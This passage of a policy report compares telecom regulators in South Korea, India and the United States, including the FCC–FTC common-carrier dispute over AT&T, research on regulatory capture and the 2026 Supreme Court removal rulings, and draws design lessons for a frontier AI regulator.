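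In October 2012, a Korea Times article said that the KCC had almost lost control of the broadcasting and mobile markets and that the next government might split it up. The blog Korea Information Society (2012) objected that the KCC had been created because of separate regulation.

The next president, Park Geun-hye, split the Korea Communications Commission (KCC) anyway. She wanted a new ministry to take over promoting the broadcasting industry, and the National Assembly was deadlocked over the plan in February 2013, according to Korea Information Society (2013). The parties eventually agreed to leave traditional television with the KCC, give pay television to the new ministry and divide spectrum policy among three bodies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in a country profile, calls the result irregular and attributes it to bargaining between the ruling party and the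 opposition.

This returned IPTV to a ministry five years after the merger had taken it away from one. When the three providers needed to renew their licences in 2023, the science ministry scored and approved their applications, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Grants Reauthorization to Three IPTV Companies*. The KCC kept the most politically sensitive work, including choosing board members for public broadcasters.

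That work eventually led to the KCC's abolition. In the summer of 2024 only two of its five members were in office, both chosen by President Yoon Suk Yeol, and they appointed new directors to public broadcasters' boards. The opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, impeached the chairwoman, Lee Jin-sook, two days after she took office. The Constitutional Court split four to four in January 2025, which returned her to her post. After Yoon was removed and the other party's candidate won the presidency, the Assembly abolished the KCC and replaced it on October 1, 2025, with a seven-member commission. The change ended Lee's term early and moved oversight of pay television back from the science ministry to the new commission.

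The merger ended the fight over who could license IPTV, but responsibility for IPTV has since moved to a ministry and back. The merger also gave telecom decisions to a body whose seats the political parties fought over. That fight predated the merger, since the president and the Assembly had also chosen the KBC's members, and governments had tried to control Korean broadcasters for decades. But before 2008, a deadlock over the broadcasters' boards could not have paralysed a telecom regulator as well. An AI office would run the same risk if Congress put it inside an agency with a more partisan job, even if the agency had excellent engineers.

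### India's regulator without the licences

India created the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) in 1997, after it had begun letting private companies compete with the government's telephone service. The Department of Telecommunications ran the telephones in most of the country, while MTNL, a state-owned company, served Delhi and Mumbai. The department also decided which private companies could compete with these services and on what terms.

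The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act of 1997 let TRAI set prices and regulate the connections between networks. But TRAI could only "recommend" when the government should license a new company and on what conditions. The act left unclear whether the government had to ask for a recommendation before issuing a licence.

The government soon tested this by allowing MTNL to enter the mobile market. TRAI ruled that the department should have asked for its recommendation first. The Delhi High Court disagreed in July 1998, holding in *Union of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* that the government could issue licences without consulting TRAI, and that TRAI could not decide disputes between the government and the companies it licensed. Private companies therefore could not complain to the regulator about the terms set by the government, which was also their competitor.

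A second ruling weakened TRAI's power over the connections between networks. Mobile customers used to pay to receive calls. In 1999 TRAI introduced a rule that the caller should pay instead, with the landline company passing part of the money to the mobile company. MTNL sued, and in January 2000 the High Court struck the rule down in *MTNL v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India*, holding that TRAI could not change revenue-sharing terms already in companies' licences. Mobile customers continued to pay for incoming calls until 2003.

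The government changed the law by ordinance on January 24, 2000, within days of the second ruling. The ordinance dismissed all of TRAI's members and moved disputes from TRAI to a new court-like body, the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal. Parliament later turned the ordinance into an amending act.

| Question | The 1997 act, as the High Court read it | After the 2000 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
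| Who issues licences? | The government | The government |
| Must the government ask TRAI first? | No | Yes, but it can reject the advice after asking TRAI to reconsider |
| Can TRAI change connection terms in existing licences? | No | Yes |
| Who decides disputes between the government and a licensed company? | Not TRAI | The tribunal |
| Who hears appeals against TRAI? | The ordinary courts | The tribunal, then the Supreme Court |

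The amendment gave TRAI a guaranteed say on new licences and clearer power over connections between networks, but took away its power to judge disputes. The dismissal of TRAI's members also showed that the government could remove a regulator's whole leadership by changing the law. South Korea's National Assembly removed the KCC's chairwoman the same way 25 years later.

Fights over jurisdiction weren't the only cause of trouble in India either. The judges had a reasonable argument that TRAI's power to recommend didn't let it decide. MTNL had a commercial reason to challenge the rule on mobile calls, which would have made it share revenue with its competitors. Many private companies had also promised higher licence fees than they could pay. The government dealt with this in 1999 by replacing fixed fees with a share of the companies' revenue, which TRAI could not have done alone.

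The design of the 1997 act still made the conflict much more likely. Parliament had created a regulator to make competition fair but left licensing with the department, which was also the largest competitor. Where the act was unclear, the department had a reason to argue for the reading that left it with more power. The government reduced this conflict of interest in October 2000 by moving the department's telephone business into a separate state-owned company, BSNL. Frontier AI oversight could have a milder version of the same weakness if Congress told CAISI to advise on dangerous models but left every decision to a department that also promotes the AI industry.

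TRAI's boundaries with other agencies remained unclear even after its boundary with the telecom department was settled. In 2017 India's competition authority opened an investigation into whether older mobile companies had conspired to deny a new rival, Reliance Jio, enough connections to their networks. TRAI was already responsible for those connections. In December 2018, in *Competition Commission of India v. Bharti Airtel*, the Supreme Court ruled that the competition authority had to wait until TRAI had decided whether the companies had broken the telecom rules.

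## How did the line between the FCC and the FTC leave conduct without an enforcer?

South Korean law had two definitions that both fitted IPTV. American law had the same trouble with broadband, and the definition decided which agency could act against a company that misled its customers. The FTC can't police such conduct by common carriers, which Congress leaves to the FCC. The two agencies mostly agreed on how far that exemption reached, but gaps opened because a court interpreted it differently and because the FCC kept changing whether broadband counted as common carriage.

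### An exemption written for railroads

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, railroads and telephone companies already had a regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. To keep the two agencies from clashing, Congress exempted "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce" from the FTC's main power. Congress moved regulation of telephone companies to the new FCC in 1934 and updated the exemption to match in 1938. Judge Margaret McKeown traces this history in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2018) and notes that Congress has never defined "common carrier" for the exemption. The Communications Act defines the term circularly, as someone "engaged as a common carrier for hire".

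This vagueness mattered more once telephone companies also sold internet access, television and home security. It was unclear whether internet access was common carriage, and whether a company that was a common carrier in its phone business was exempt from FTC jurisdiction in its other businesses too.

### Broadband changes sides

Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a company is treated as a common carrier when it provides a "telecommunications service", which carries information the customer chooses between points the customer picks, without changing it. An "information service" offers the ability to acquire, store or process information, and its provider is not a common carrier. Broadband has features of both. It delivers an email unchanged, but the provider also runs computers that look up web addresses and store copies of popular pages.

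| Date | Decision | Broadband's class | Agency that could act against deceptive sales of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002–2007 | FCC rulings on cable, telephone-line and wireless broadband | Information service | FTC |
| March 2015 | FCC order under President Obama | Telecommunications service | FCC |
| December 2017, in effect from June 2018 | FCC order under President Trump | Information service | FTC |
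| April 2024 | FCC order under President Biden, which a court blocked | Unchanged in practice | FTC |
| January 2025 | Court ruling against the 2024 order | Information service | FTC |

The FCC reclassified broadband in 2015 because it wanted net neutrality rules, which stop broadband providers from blocking or slowing websites for commercial reasons. A court had held in 2014 that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers. As a side effect of the reclassification, the FTC lost jurisdiction over broadband providers, which changed who protected their customers from false advertising.

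Courts upheld both the 2015 order and the contradictory 2017 order because judges then accepted any reasonable agency reading of the statute. After *Loper Bright* ended that deference, the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statutory definitions itself in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) and held that broadband is an information service. According to Communications Daily's *Wireline Bureau Reverts to PreNet Neutrality Rules* (2025), an FCC bureau confirmed in July 2025 that rules revised following the 2024 order had never taken effect.

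Public interest groups let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass in August 2025. They apparently did so partly to avoid a precedent that could prevent future FCC rules, according to Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025). A later FCC could try again, but it would have to persuade judges that its reading of the law was the best one, not just a reasonable one.

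### Two agencies and one data plan

AT&T sold early iPhone customers "unlimited" mobile data for a flat monthly fee. It stopped offering the plan to new customers in 2010 but let existing ones keep it. In 2011 it began slowing their connections for the rest of the month once they had used a set amount of data, whether or not the network was busy. Customers on plans with a data limit didn't face these slowdowns.

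The FTC (2014) sued AT&T that October, alleging that the company had misled millions of people and cut some speeds by nearly 90 percent. eWeek's *FCC, FTC Sue AT&T for Throttling Data Speeds for Millions of Customers* reported AT&T's response that the slowdowns affected only about 3 percent of its customers, that it had told customers about them on bills and by text message, and that its press release had led to nearly 2,000 news stories. The FTC alleged that these notices did not say how severe the slowdowns would be.

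AT&T also argued that the FTC had no authority to sue a common carrier. In 2014, AT&T's voice service was common carriage, but its mobile data service was not. Five months after the lawsuit began, the FCC reclassified mobile data as common carriage, and AT&T argued that this ended the case even for conduct before the change.

In June 2015 the FCC proposed its own fine of $100 million. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2015) relied on a 2010 rule that required broadband providers to disclose how they managed their networks. The commissioners split three to two along party lines. Perkins Coie's *FCC's $100M AT&T Penalty Based on Net Neutrality Transparency* (2015) called the size of the fine unprecedented and the action part of an "escalating turf battle" with the FTC, since both agencies were now pursuing the same conduct.

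The FCC never finalized the $100 million fine against AT&T while its Democratic chairman, Tom Wheeler, was in office. He could have settled with AT&T or called a vote on a final order, but neither had happened by December 2017, according to Axios' *How the FCC's $100 million fine against AT&T faded away* (2017). By then the chairman was Ajit Pai, one of the two commissioners who had voted against the fine.

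### How a small telephone business could have shielded a large company

On August 29, 2016, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the dismissal of the FTC's lawsuit. Judge Richard Clifton's opinion, *Federal Trade Commission v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2016), held that the exemption depends on a company's status, so the FTC has no authority over any of a common carrier's businesses.

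Clifton had a serious argument from the text. The same sentence of the statute exempts banks, and everyone agreed that it exempted them entirely. It also exempts meatpackers, but only "insofar as" they are subject to the law on meatpacking. Congress therefore knew how to write a partial exemption but had not written one for common carriers.

The meatpacking clause also shows what can go wrong with an exemption based on status. Until 1958 it lacked the words "insofar as". According to a House report that year, the FTC had no jurisdiction over many large grocery chains because they owned at least 20 percent of a packinghouse. The agriculture secretary was responsible for policing unfair practices even when packers sold sporting goods. Congress then added the two words.

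In 1959 a different appeals court refused to let a soup company use the older wording to escape the FTC when products containing meat made up less than 3 percent of its sales. Clifton distinguished AT&T from that company because telephone service was a large part of AT&T's business. But he rejected the other court's reasoning, saying that judges may not rewrite a statute to make it work better. His own test required no minimum amount of carrier business, so a retailer or a software company could have bought a small telephone business and claimed immunity from the FTC for everything it sold. His opinion did not settle whether that claim would hold if the company kept the telephone business in a separate subsidiary.

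The FCC's decision the year before widened the ruling's reach, a combination that Proskauer's *Of Lunch Stands and Merry-Go-Rounds* (2016) pointed out. The 2015 order had made every broadband provider, including cable companies, a common carrier, so a test based on status could also put their other businesses beyond the FTC's authority.

The FCC could not take over the cases the FTC had lost. Its power over carriers covers conduct connected with their communications services, which leaves out much of what a modern telephone company sells. Even where it could act, it had weaker remedies. As McKeown explains, the FCC can't seek refunds for customers and can penalize only conduct from the past year. In a case opened in June 2015, it could normally have penalized conduct only as far back as June 2014, about three years after AT&T began slowing its customers down.

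### The reversal

The FTC asked a larger panel of the same court to rehear the case, and the FCC filed a supporting brief warning that a test based on status could "open a potentially substantial regulatory gap". The court agreed on May 9, 2017, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission v. AT&T Mobility, LLC*, and the 2016 opinion then stopped being binding precedent.

On February 26, 2018, all eleven judges ruled for the FTC. McKeown's opinion held that the exemption covers a carrier only while it is acting as one. She looked at what "common carrier" meant to courts around 1914. Railroads and shipping lines already ran other businesses by then, and judges had treated those businesses as outside the rules for carriers. A 1912 Supreme Court case, for example, involved a carrier with lunch stands, merry-go-rounds and bowling alleys.

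Both opinions discuss a speech by the congressman who managed the FTC bill in 1914. McKeown gave weight to his remark that a railroad's outside work ought to fall under the new commission. Clifton pointed out that the congressman had also said "I do not know" about how far the bill went. Congress could have made the sentence clear with two more words. Without them, it took more than three years of litigation before eleven judges agreed on what it meant.

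The table shows which of the two agencies could act against deceptive sales by a company that offers ordinary telephone service, broadband and home security.

| | Broadband is common carriage | Broadband is an information service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption covers carrier activity (2018 ruling) | FCC for broadband; FTC for home security | FTC for both |
| Exemption covers the whole company (2016 ruling) | FCC for broadband; generally neither for home security | FCC for broadband disclosures only; generally neither for anything else |

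AT&T's conduct from 2011 to 2014 was left without an enforcer, the worst outcome for customers, and other broadband companies with telephone businesses nearly ended up in the same position. In December 2017 the FCC voted to turn broadband back into an information service, without knowing whether the court would let the FTC take over. If the 2016 reading had survived, those companies would have left the FCC's main supervision without returning to the FTC's. The court rejected that reading about three and a half months before the FCC's order took effect.

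This gap was brief and limited. The 2016 ruling was binding for a little over eight months, in one region, and state attorneys general could still sue under their own laws. But the gap hurt AT&T's customers, who waited five years for a result. In November 2019 the FTC announced that AT&T had agreed to pay $60 million in partial refunds and to disclose any limits on its data plans prominently. The FTC had counted more than 3.5 million affected customers, so an equal split would have given each about $17.

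A customer might not get a refund now. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the provision the FTC had relied on for suits like this one doesn't authorize refunds. The FTC can still recover customers' money in other ways, but they are slower or narrower.

These events only partly fit the prediction that agencies will compete for attractive work and leave the rest. Both agencies pursued AT&T over its data plans, which looks like competition, and the FCC then let its own case lapse. But the FCC also defended the FTC's jurisdiction in court, which an agency concerned only with its own territory would have had little reason to do.

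### What remained of broadband privacy law

The other gap concerned what broadband providers could do with their customers' data. The FTC handled such cases until the 2015 order moved them to the FCC, which had no privacy framework for broadband at the time, according to Next TV's *FCC, FTC to Team on Consumer Protection*. In October 2016, the FCC adopted rules that would have required providers to get a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive information, such as the websites the customer visited.

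Congress repealed those rules under the Congressional Review Act before most of them took effect, and President Trump signed the repeal on April 3, 2017. The act allows a simple majority to cancel a recent regulation and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

The repeal left some legal protections in place. Section 222 of the Communications Act still required telecommunications carriers, which then included broadband providers, to protect the confidentiality of their customers' information. Section 201(b) still prohibited unjust and unreasonable practices. The FCC could enforce both provisions case by case. Federal wiretapping law and state consumer laws also remained.

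There was no longer any detailed federal rule about consent for broadband data. The FCC's older privacy rules covered telephone service, and in 2015 it had decided not to apply them to broadband. The FTC could not step in, because providing broadband was now a carrier activity. In July 2017, FTC staff told the FCC that this obstacle would remain whichever way the court ruled on AT&T (FTC, 2017).

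That arrangement lasted until June 2018, when broadband became an information service again. For the fourteen months before then, the FCC had the legal power to protect broadband customers' privacy but had lost its detailed rules, and its chairman wanted to give the job to the FTC. After the change, Sections 222 and 201(b) no longer applied to broadband, and the FTC regained the power to sue providers over unfair or deceptive uses of data. An FTC lawsuit can punish a provider for breaking a privacy promise, but it does not create a general rule requiring consent in advance.

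### Did the agencies' agreements help?

The FCC and the FTC tried to manage the boundary with written agreements. The first on general consumer protection dates from November 2015. Kelley Drye's *FCC and FTC Reach Consumer Protection Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)* lists its terms. The agencies would consult each other on investigations that touched the other's jurisdiction, meet regularly, name liaison officers and share complaint data as far as feasible. They would bring joint cases "where appropriate". They also said they believed the FTC could pursue a carrier's businesses outside common carriage.

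Nine months later, Clifton's panel considered the agencies' shared belief and rejected it. Kelley Drye had predicted the agreement's weakness, noting that only the courts and Congress could settle how far the exemption went. McKeown later cited the agreement with approval, as an ordinary example of two agencies sharing oversight, but she relied mainly on the statute and a century of court decisions.

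The December 2017 agreement divided the work more precisely. Broadband providers had to publish how they managed their networks. The FCC would act against providers that failed to publish, and the FTC would act against those that published false statements or otherwise treated customers unfairly. Kelley Drye's *On the Eve of the FCC's Reclassification of Broadband Services* (2017) quotes FCC commissioner Mignon Clyburn calling the agreement a "smoke and mirrors PR stunt". The article warned that the FTC might be unable to do its part if the court upheld the 2016 ruling. The National Law Review noted that neither agency was bound by the other's actions. The agreement also gave customers no remedy if either agency failed to act.

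It is hard to show that either agreement changed what the agencies did, because they could already cooperate without one. The FCC and the FTC worked together on a case against AT&T a year before their first agreement. In October 2014 AT&T agreed to pay $105 million to end that case, which was over charges that it had added to phone bills for services customers never ordered. Brann & Isaacson's *FTC Takes Aim at AT&T* breaks this down into $80 million for customers and $25 million in penalties and fees. The $60 million settlement doesn't show an effect either, since the FTC had sued before either agreement existed. After the 2017 change, the FTC's chairman, Joseph Simons, said "we are actively looking" for misconduct by broadband providers, as Eggerton reported in *FTC Won't Be Neutral on Net Neutrality*, but this statement of intent doesn't show what customers got.

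A third agreement shows how fragile such arrangements are. In April 2024 the agencies signed the *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet FCC-FTC Memorandum of Understanding*, which would have ended the 2017 agreement and kept the 2015 one. It depended on the FCC's 2024 order taking effect, which never happened. The 2017 division of work therefore presumably still stands, though a broadband customer with a complaint would have trouble working that out without legal help.

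### Writing the exemption for an AI law

Suppose Congress creates a frontier AI regulator and, to avoid duplication, exempts "medical device manufacturers subject to FDA regulation". A frontier developer that sold one X-ray tool could argue that the regulator had no power over any of its models. The clause should instead exempt a company only "insofar as" it makes or sells a device that the FDA regulates. The FDA would then regulate the X-ray tool, and the AI regulator would oversee everything else the company does.

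Defining the exemption by activity isn't enough if an agency can redefine the activity. Broadband moved between the FCC and the FTC even under the activity-based reading that both agencies preferred, because the FCC's decision about net neutrality also set the limits of the FTC's power. An AI law could prevent a gap in enforcement by keeping the second agency's authority in place until the first has working rules and has begun to enforce them. It should also state that a change of classification doesn't end lawsuits over earlier conduct. AT&T argued in 2015 and again in 2018 that it does, and judges had to address the argument both times.

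Where two agencies can both act, the law should name one to go first and set a deadline after which the other may proceed. For example, the lead agency might have 90 days to open a case against a developer that has broken its own safety plan. The FCC announced a $100 million fine and then took no visible action for two and a half years, and no one was responsible for asking why. The backup agency would also need remedies at least as strong as the lead agency's, or a developer would benefit from having its case moved there.

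## Are regulators of a single industry captured more easily?

Scholars have long suspected that an agency that deals with the same companies year after year comes to share their views. The FCC announced a $100 million fine against AT&T in 2015 and then gradually stopped pursuing the case, though nothing public shows that AT&T's influence was the reason. If the scholars are right, Congress has a reason to hesitate before creating an agency that oversees only a handful of AI developers.

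### One industry, one agency

In 1971, the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries often want regulation because they can profit from it, for example through rules that keep out new competitors. According to the Texas Politics Project, an agency that regulates one industry is so exposed to capture because the companies in that industry care more than anyone else about what the agency does. In its example of Texas oil and gas, producers with millions at stake send lawyers to hearings, while drivers who pay slightly too much for fuel don't attend.

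The legal scholar Jonathan Macey applied this idea to agency design in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992). A single-industry regulator gets most of its information from that industry and hires people who have worked in it. Its staff also build careers on knowing that industry, so their prospects suffer if it shrinks. A regulator of several industries hears from companies that disagree with each other, and a favor to one may bring a complaint from another. Macey thought legislators understood this when they designed agencies. On his account, a captured agency may be doing what Congress intended, because Congress chose the narrow design to protect a bargain with the industry.

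Regulation after 1970 seems to support the distinction. Bagley, a law professor, told a Senate committee in 2010 that capture theory became harder to defend once Congress had passed pollution and workplace safety laws that applied across the economy. It was difficult to argue that industry had obtained those laws for its own benefit. But Stigler's evidence was already weak. A regulator may agree with an industry because the industry won it over or because the industry is right, and Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler's evidence didn't rule out other explanations, including that regulators were serving the public.

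### Why two regulators may cost more to corrupt

Macey's argument is about how many industries a regulator oversees, while Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, study how many regulators oversee a company. In their mathematical model, regulators learn information that the company would pay them to withhold, and some regulators would accept the payment.

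A simplified example with invented numbers shows how dividing the work can help. Suppose an AI developer has two safety failures to hide. It loses $3 million if one comes out and $10 million if both do. An inspector who has found both can charge up to $10 million for silence.

Now suppose two inspectors have each found one failure, and neither knows what the other found. If the other inspector reports a failure, hiding this one saves the developer $7 million. If there is no other failure, hiding it saves only $3 million. An inspector who wants to be sure the developer will accept can therefore ask for no more than $3 million, so the two inspectors together can ask for $6 million. The government can prevent the deal by paying inspectors more to report failures than the developer would pay to hide them, which costs just over $10 million with one inspector and just over $6 million with two.

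The result depends on inspectors making offers that any developer would accept, but an inspector willing to risk refusal might ask for $7 million. The protection also disappears if the inspectors share information, since each then knows as much as the single inspector did. This is a problem for most coordination proposals, which call for agencies to share information.

Outright bribery is rare among American regulators, but the hope of a well-paid job later could work in a similar way.

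The two arguments can support opposite designs. If Congress gave the FTC sole power over frontier AI, the regulator would oversee many industries, as Macey would prefer, but each developer would have only one regulator to win over. With two specialized AI agencies, each developer would have two regulators to win over, but each agency would oversee only one industry.

### What a broad regulator may not know

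A regulator of many industries may not understand any of them well enough to challenge what a company says about itself. It may also ignore the industries that matter least to it. Federal regulation of telephone companies, for example, began in 1910, when Congress gave authority over interstate telephone service to the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose main business was transportation. According to Jamison's *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission*, the commission did little, if anything, about telephone companies' prices and practices.

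Specialist regulators can neglect their duties too. When Congress created the FCC to regulate communications in 1934, it made the agency responsible for dividing telephone companies' costs between local and long-distance service, which affected what customers paid for each. The FCC failed to do this until the late 1960s.

It is also hard to say how many industries the FCC regulates. Sindik (2012), in *Two Dominant Industries, One Regulatory Agency*, notes that most research assumes a single dominant industry, whereas broadcasters and wireless companies now compete for the FCC's favor. That competition may give the commission better information. However, her study is about how the companies lobby and doesn't compare the FCC with a single-industry agency.

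Some countries have telecom regulators that also oversee other industries. Germany's Federal Network Agency, for example, also regulates electricity, gas, post and railways. Differences in phone prices between these countries and those with telecom-only regulators can't show that the number of industries affects capture, because countries don't choose these designs at random. A small country may combine its regulators because it has few specialists, and the same shortage may make regulation worse whatever the design.

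### The FCC and the companies it regulated

For decades the FCC's telephone work mostly concerned AT&T, so it is a good place to look for capture, and the record is mixed. In the 1950s the commission let AT&T forbid customers to use the Hush-A-Phone, a device that clipped onto a telephone to keep conversations private, until a court overruled the commission. But in 1959 the commission opened radio frequencies that later let MCI compete with AT&T between cities.

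Mobile phones fit the theory even less well, because the FCC was slow to give AT&T what it wanted. AT&T's laboratory developed the idea of a cellular network in 1947 and asked for a large block of frequencies. As Jamison recounts, the FCC allocated enough for 23 simultaneous conversations in each area, and it did not authorize commercial cellular service until 1982.

Political scientists have tested the theory on individual commissioners. William Gormley (1979) studied whether FCC members who had worked in broadcasting voted differently from the others. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports his finding that commissioners hired from the industry were more likely to make decisions that favored it. Votes also differed by party. Jeffrey Cohen (1986) studied members' careers both before and after their time on the commission, and found that those who left for industry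 jobs became friendlier to the industry mainly near the end of their time in office.

Both studies found a link between careers and votes at the FCC, but they can't show that the careers caused the votes. A president who wants lenient regulation may choose people from the industry because they already favor leniency. The studies also can't show whether a broader agency would have done better, because they looked only at the FCC.

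Two later FCC chairmen show that a regulator's past career can be a poor predictor of his decisions. Tom Wheeler had led the main lobbying groups for cable and wireless companies, yet in 2015 he imposed the net neutrality rules that both industries fought. Ajit Pai, once a lawyer for Verizon, repealed them. Each did what his party wanted, Wheeler as a Democrat and Pai as a Republican.

A larger study suggests that FCC commissioners' party and industry jobs both matter, at least to what they talk about. According to NewsLab, the study covered 7,530 speeches and statements made between 1994 and 2017. Speeches are weaker evidence than votes, because a commissioner can talk about competition and vote against it.

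The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, found that the last seven commissioners to leave the FCC had gone on to corporate boards and senior advisory jobs. This shows that companies value former commissioners, but the companies might be paying for knowledge of the rules, for contacts, or for past favors.

Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, tries to separate these explanations using the career histories of every commissioner on 17 independent US commissions from 1887 to 2000. She found that companies hire former regulators for both their expertise and their connections. Agencies also hire from industry to learn how to regulate it and to win its cooperation.

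Her most useful evidence comes from genetically modified seeds, which the Agriculture Department had to approve. Between 1995 and 2010, companies with ties to a regulator got better results while that person worked at the department, but lost the advantage once the regulator moved to the company. If the company had mainly wanted expertise, its results should have stayed good or improved after the move. The pattern looks more like influence from inside the department, although companies with poor regulatory records were also more likely to form such ties.

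### When the government owns the company

In many European countries, the government had a different reason to favor the former telephone monopoly, which it regulated but still partly owned. New competitors had to pay that company to connect calls to its customers, so a high connection charge protected the government's investment.

Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman (2006) compared these charges in the 15 countries then in the European Union, from 1997 to 2003. They built a database of the rules that made each regulator more or less independent of its government. They found that charges were higher where the state owned more of the company, but this effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent.

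This evidence is stronger than a comparison of commissioners' careers because it measures a price that companies paid and follows several countries over time. But it can't rule out that governments willing to let competitors in also chose to create independent regulators. It concerns the state's influence as an owner, so it doesn't show that independence protects a regulator from private companies. The closest American parallel would be an AI regulator inside a department that also buys AI models or promotes the companies that sell them.

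### An agency without its original task

Jamison, of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the FCC's main problem is now politicians. Congress created the agency to oversee telephone monopolies and ration a few broadcast channels. The monopolies are gone, and viewers can stream video from many sources. In his view, these changes left the FCC without a clear purpose and made it a convenient political tool.

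His evidence covers presidents of both parties. In 2014 Wheeler was preparing a compromise on net neutrality when President Obama publicly asked for the strongest possible rules. Wheeler changed course, which surprised the staff who had been working on the compromise. In 2020 President Trump withdrew a Republican commissioner's renomination, apparently because the commissioner had doubted that the FCC could regulate social media as Trump wanted. In 2025 Trump questioned whether ABC and NBC should keep their licences, and within a month the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, was publicly accusing the networks of bias.

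FCC voting also became more partisan under Wheeler, when 26 percent of votes split along party lines, compared with 8 percent under other Democratic chairs since 1994 and 4 percent under Republican ones. FCC economists and analysts, who had written 46 research papers since 1980, published none between 2012 and 2017.

Jamison would close the commission and move its remaining work elsewhere. He suggests that NIST or CISA run the auctions that allocate radio frequencies, though he admits that no federal agency besides the commission has enough experts to do so.

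The evidence for political pressure is stronger than the evidence for his explanation of it. American politics became more partisan over the same years, so votes might have split even at an agency with a clear task. He also notes that the FCC's predecessor could use its licensing power to influence what stations broadcast in the 1920s, long before the FCC lost its purpose. Net neutrality is also a poor example of industry capture, since the big broadband companies opposed the rules Obama wanted.

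Half a century earlier, critics such as Henry Geller, a former FCC general counsel, had the opposite complaint, that the commission identified too closely with the powerful companies it regulated. *A Modest Proposal To Reform the Federal Communications Commission* (Geller, 1974) recommended five commissioners with 15-year terms and no reappointment, so that they would have less reason to please anyone. Congress later reduced the commission to five members but kept terms short.

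### Why independence was the remedy

City councils and state legislatures were the first to regulate American utilities. Jamison writes that they did it badly because the companies knew far more than the politicians, some of whom were corrupt. Politicians could also wait until a company had built an expensive network and then force its prices down, which discouraged others from investing. States and then Congress turned to expert commissions, whose members served staggered terms and usually couldn't be dismissed without good reason.

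Those protections were meant to limit politicians' influence, but they can make capture by industry worse, because an official whom the president can't easily dismiss is harder to remove for favoring the companies. Carrigan and Poole list capture among the possible drawbacks of independence, along with weaker accountability. Many researchers think an agency's own source of money matters more than protection from dismissal, since politicians can control an agency by threatening its budget. Some worry that fees from industry would bring the agency closer to the companies that pay them, but Carrigan and Poole found little evidence either way.

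Agency independence was never complete. Gersen cites research finding that two supposedly insulated agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, reduced their regulation immediately after Republicans took control of Congress in 1995. He also reports a theoretical argument that insulation may keep policy closer to what the typical voter wants by preventing large swings each time the presidency changes hands.

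### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

In March 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It struck down the law that let presidents remove FTC commissioners only for cause, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

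Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it. An agency exercises this power when it writes binding rules for companies, decides cases against them or sues them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions without cause. The same would almost certainly be true of members of a new AI commission with any of those powers.

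The dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The majority left some questions open, including whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's head. That question matters for AI oversight because the people who decide whether a model is dangerous may be several levels below the top.

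The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it refused to let Trump remove Fed governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court held that "cause" must mean unfitness for the job, and that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond.

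The majority also found the Fed's protection constitutional, relying on the First and Second Banks of the United States, early predecessors that Congress had designed to operate independently of the president. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the decision narrow, and Cook's case is not over. An AI regulator has no comparable early predecessor, so it would have trouble claiming the same exception.

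Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence over a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or a supermajority that would need at least one vote from the other party. Both would slow the agency down, which is a serious drawback if it has to halt a dangerous model within hours. If there were a minimum, a president who wanted the agency to do nothing could also dismiss enough members to leave it unable to act.

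### A captured agency and an obedient one

An agency that obeys the president isn't necessarily captured. A president can order a regulator to be tougher on companies than its staff would like, or dismiss an official who has grown too close to them. But presidential control can lead to capture when the companies have influence in the White House.

The June letter that took Anthropic's models offline hurt a leading developer, so it doesn't look like capture by the AI industry as a whole. But the complaint behind it reportedly came from Amazon, which had access to the Treasury secretary. The government may have acted on a real danger or given too much weight to a well-connected source, and it is hard to tell which.

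*Slaughter* also weakens the argument for dividing power among regulators. The protection against capture that Laffont and Martimort describe depends on regulators acting separately. CAISI, BIS and the FTC are different agencies, but the president can now dismiss the leaders of all three, so a company that persuades the White House may not need to persuade any of them.

### Frontier AI's influence on its regulators

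Frontier AI has most of the features that worried Macey. A few companies hold much of the expertise, decide what outside testers may see, and employ many of the people a regulator would want to hire.

Pay makes the problem worse. Most federal employees on the standard pay scale can't earn more than about $200,000 a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would equal ten years of CAISI's current budget. Meta's technology chief said Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were.

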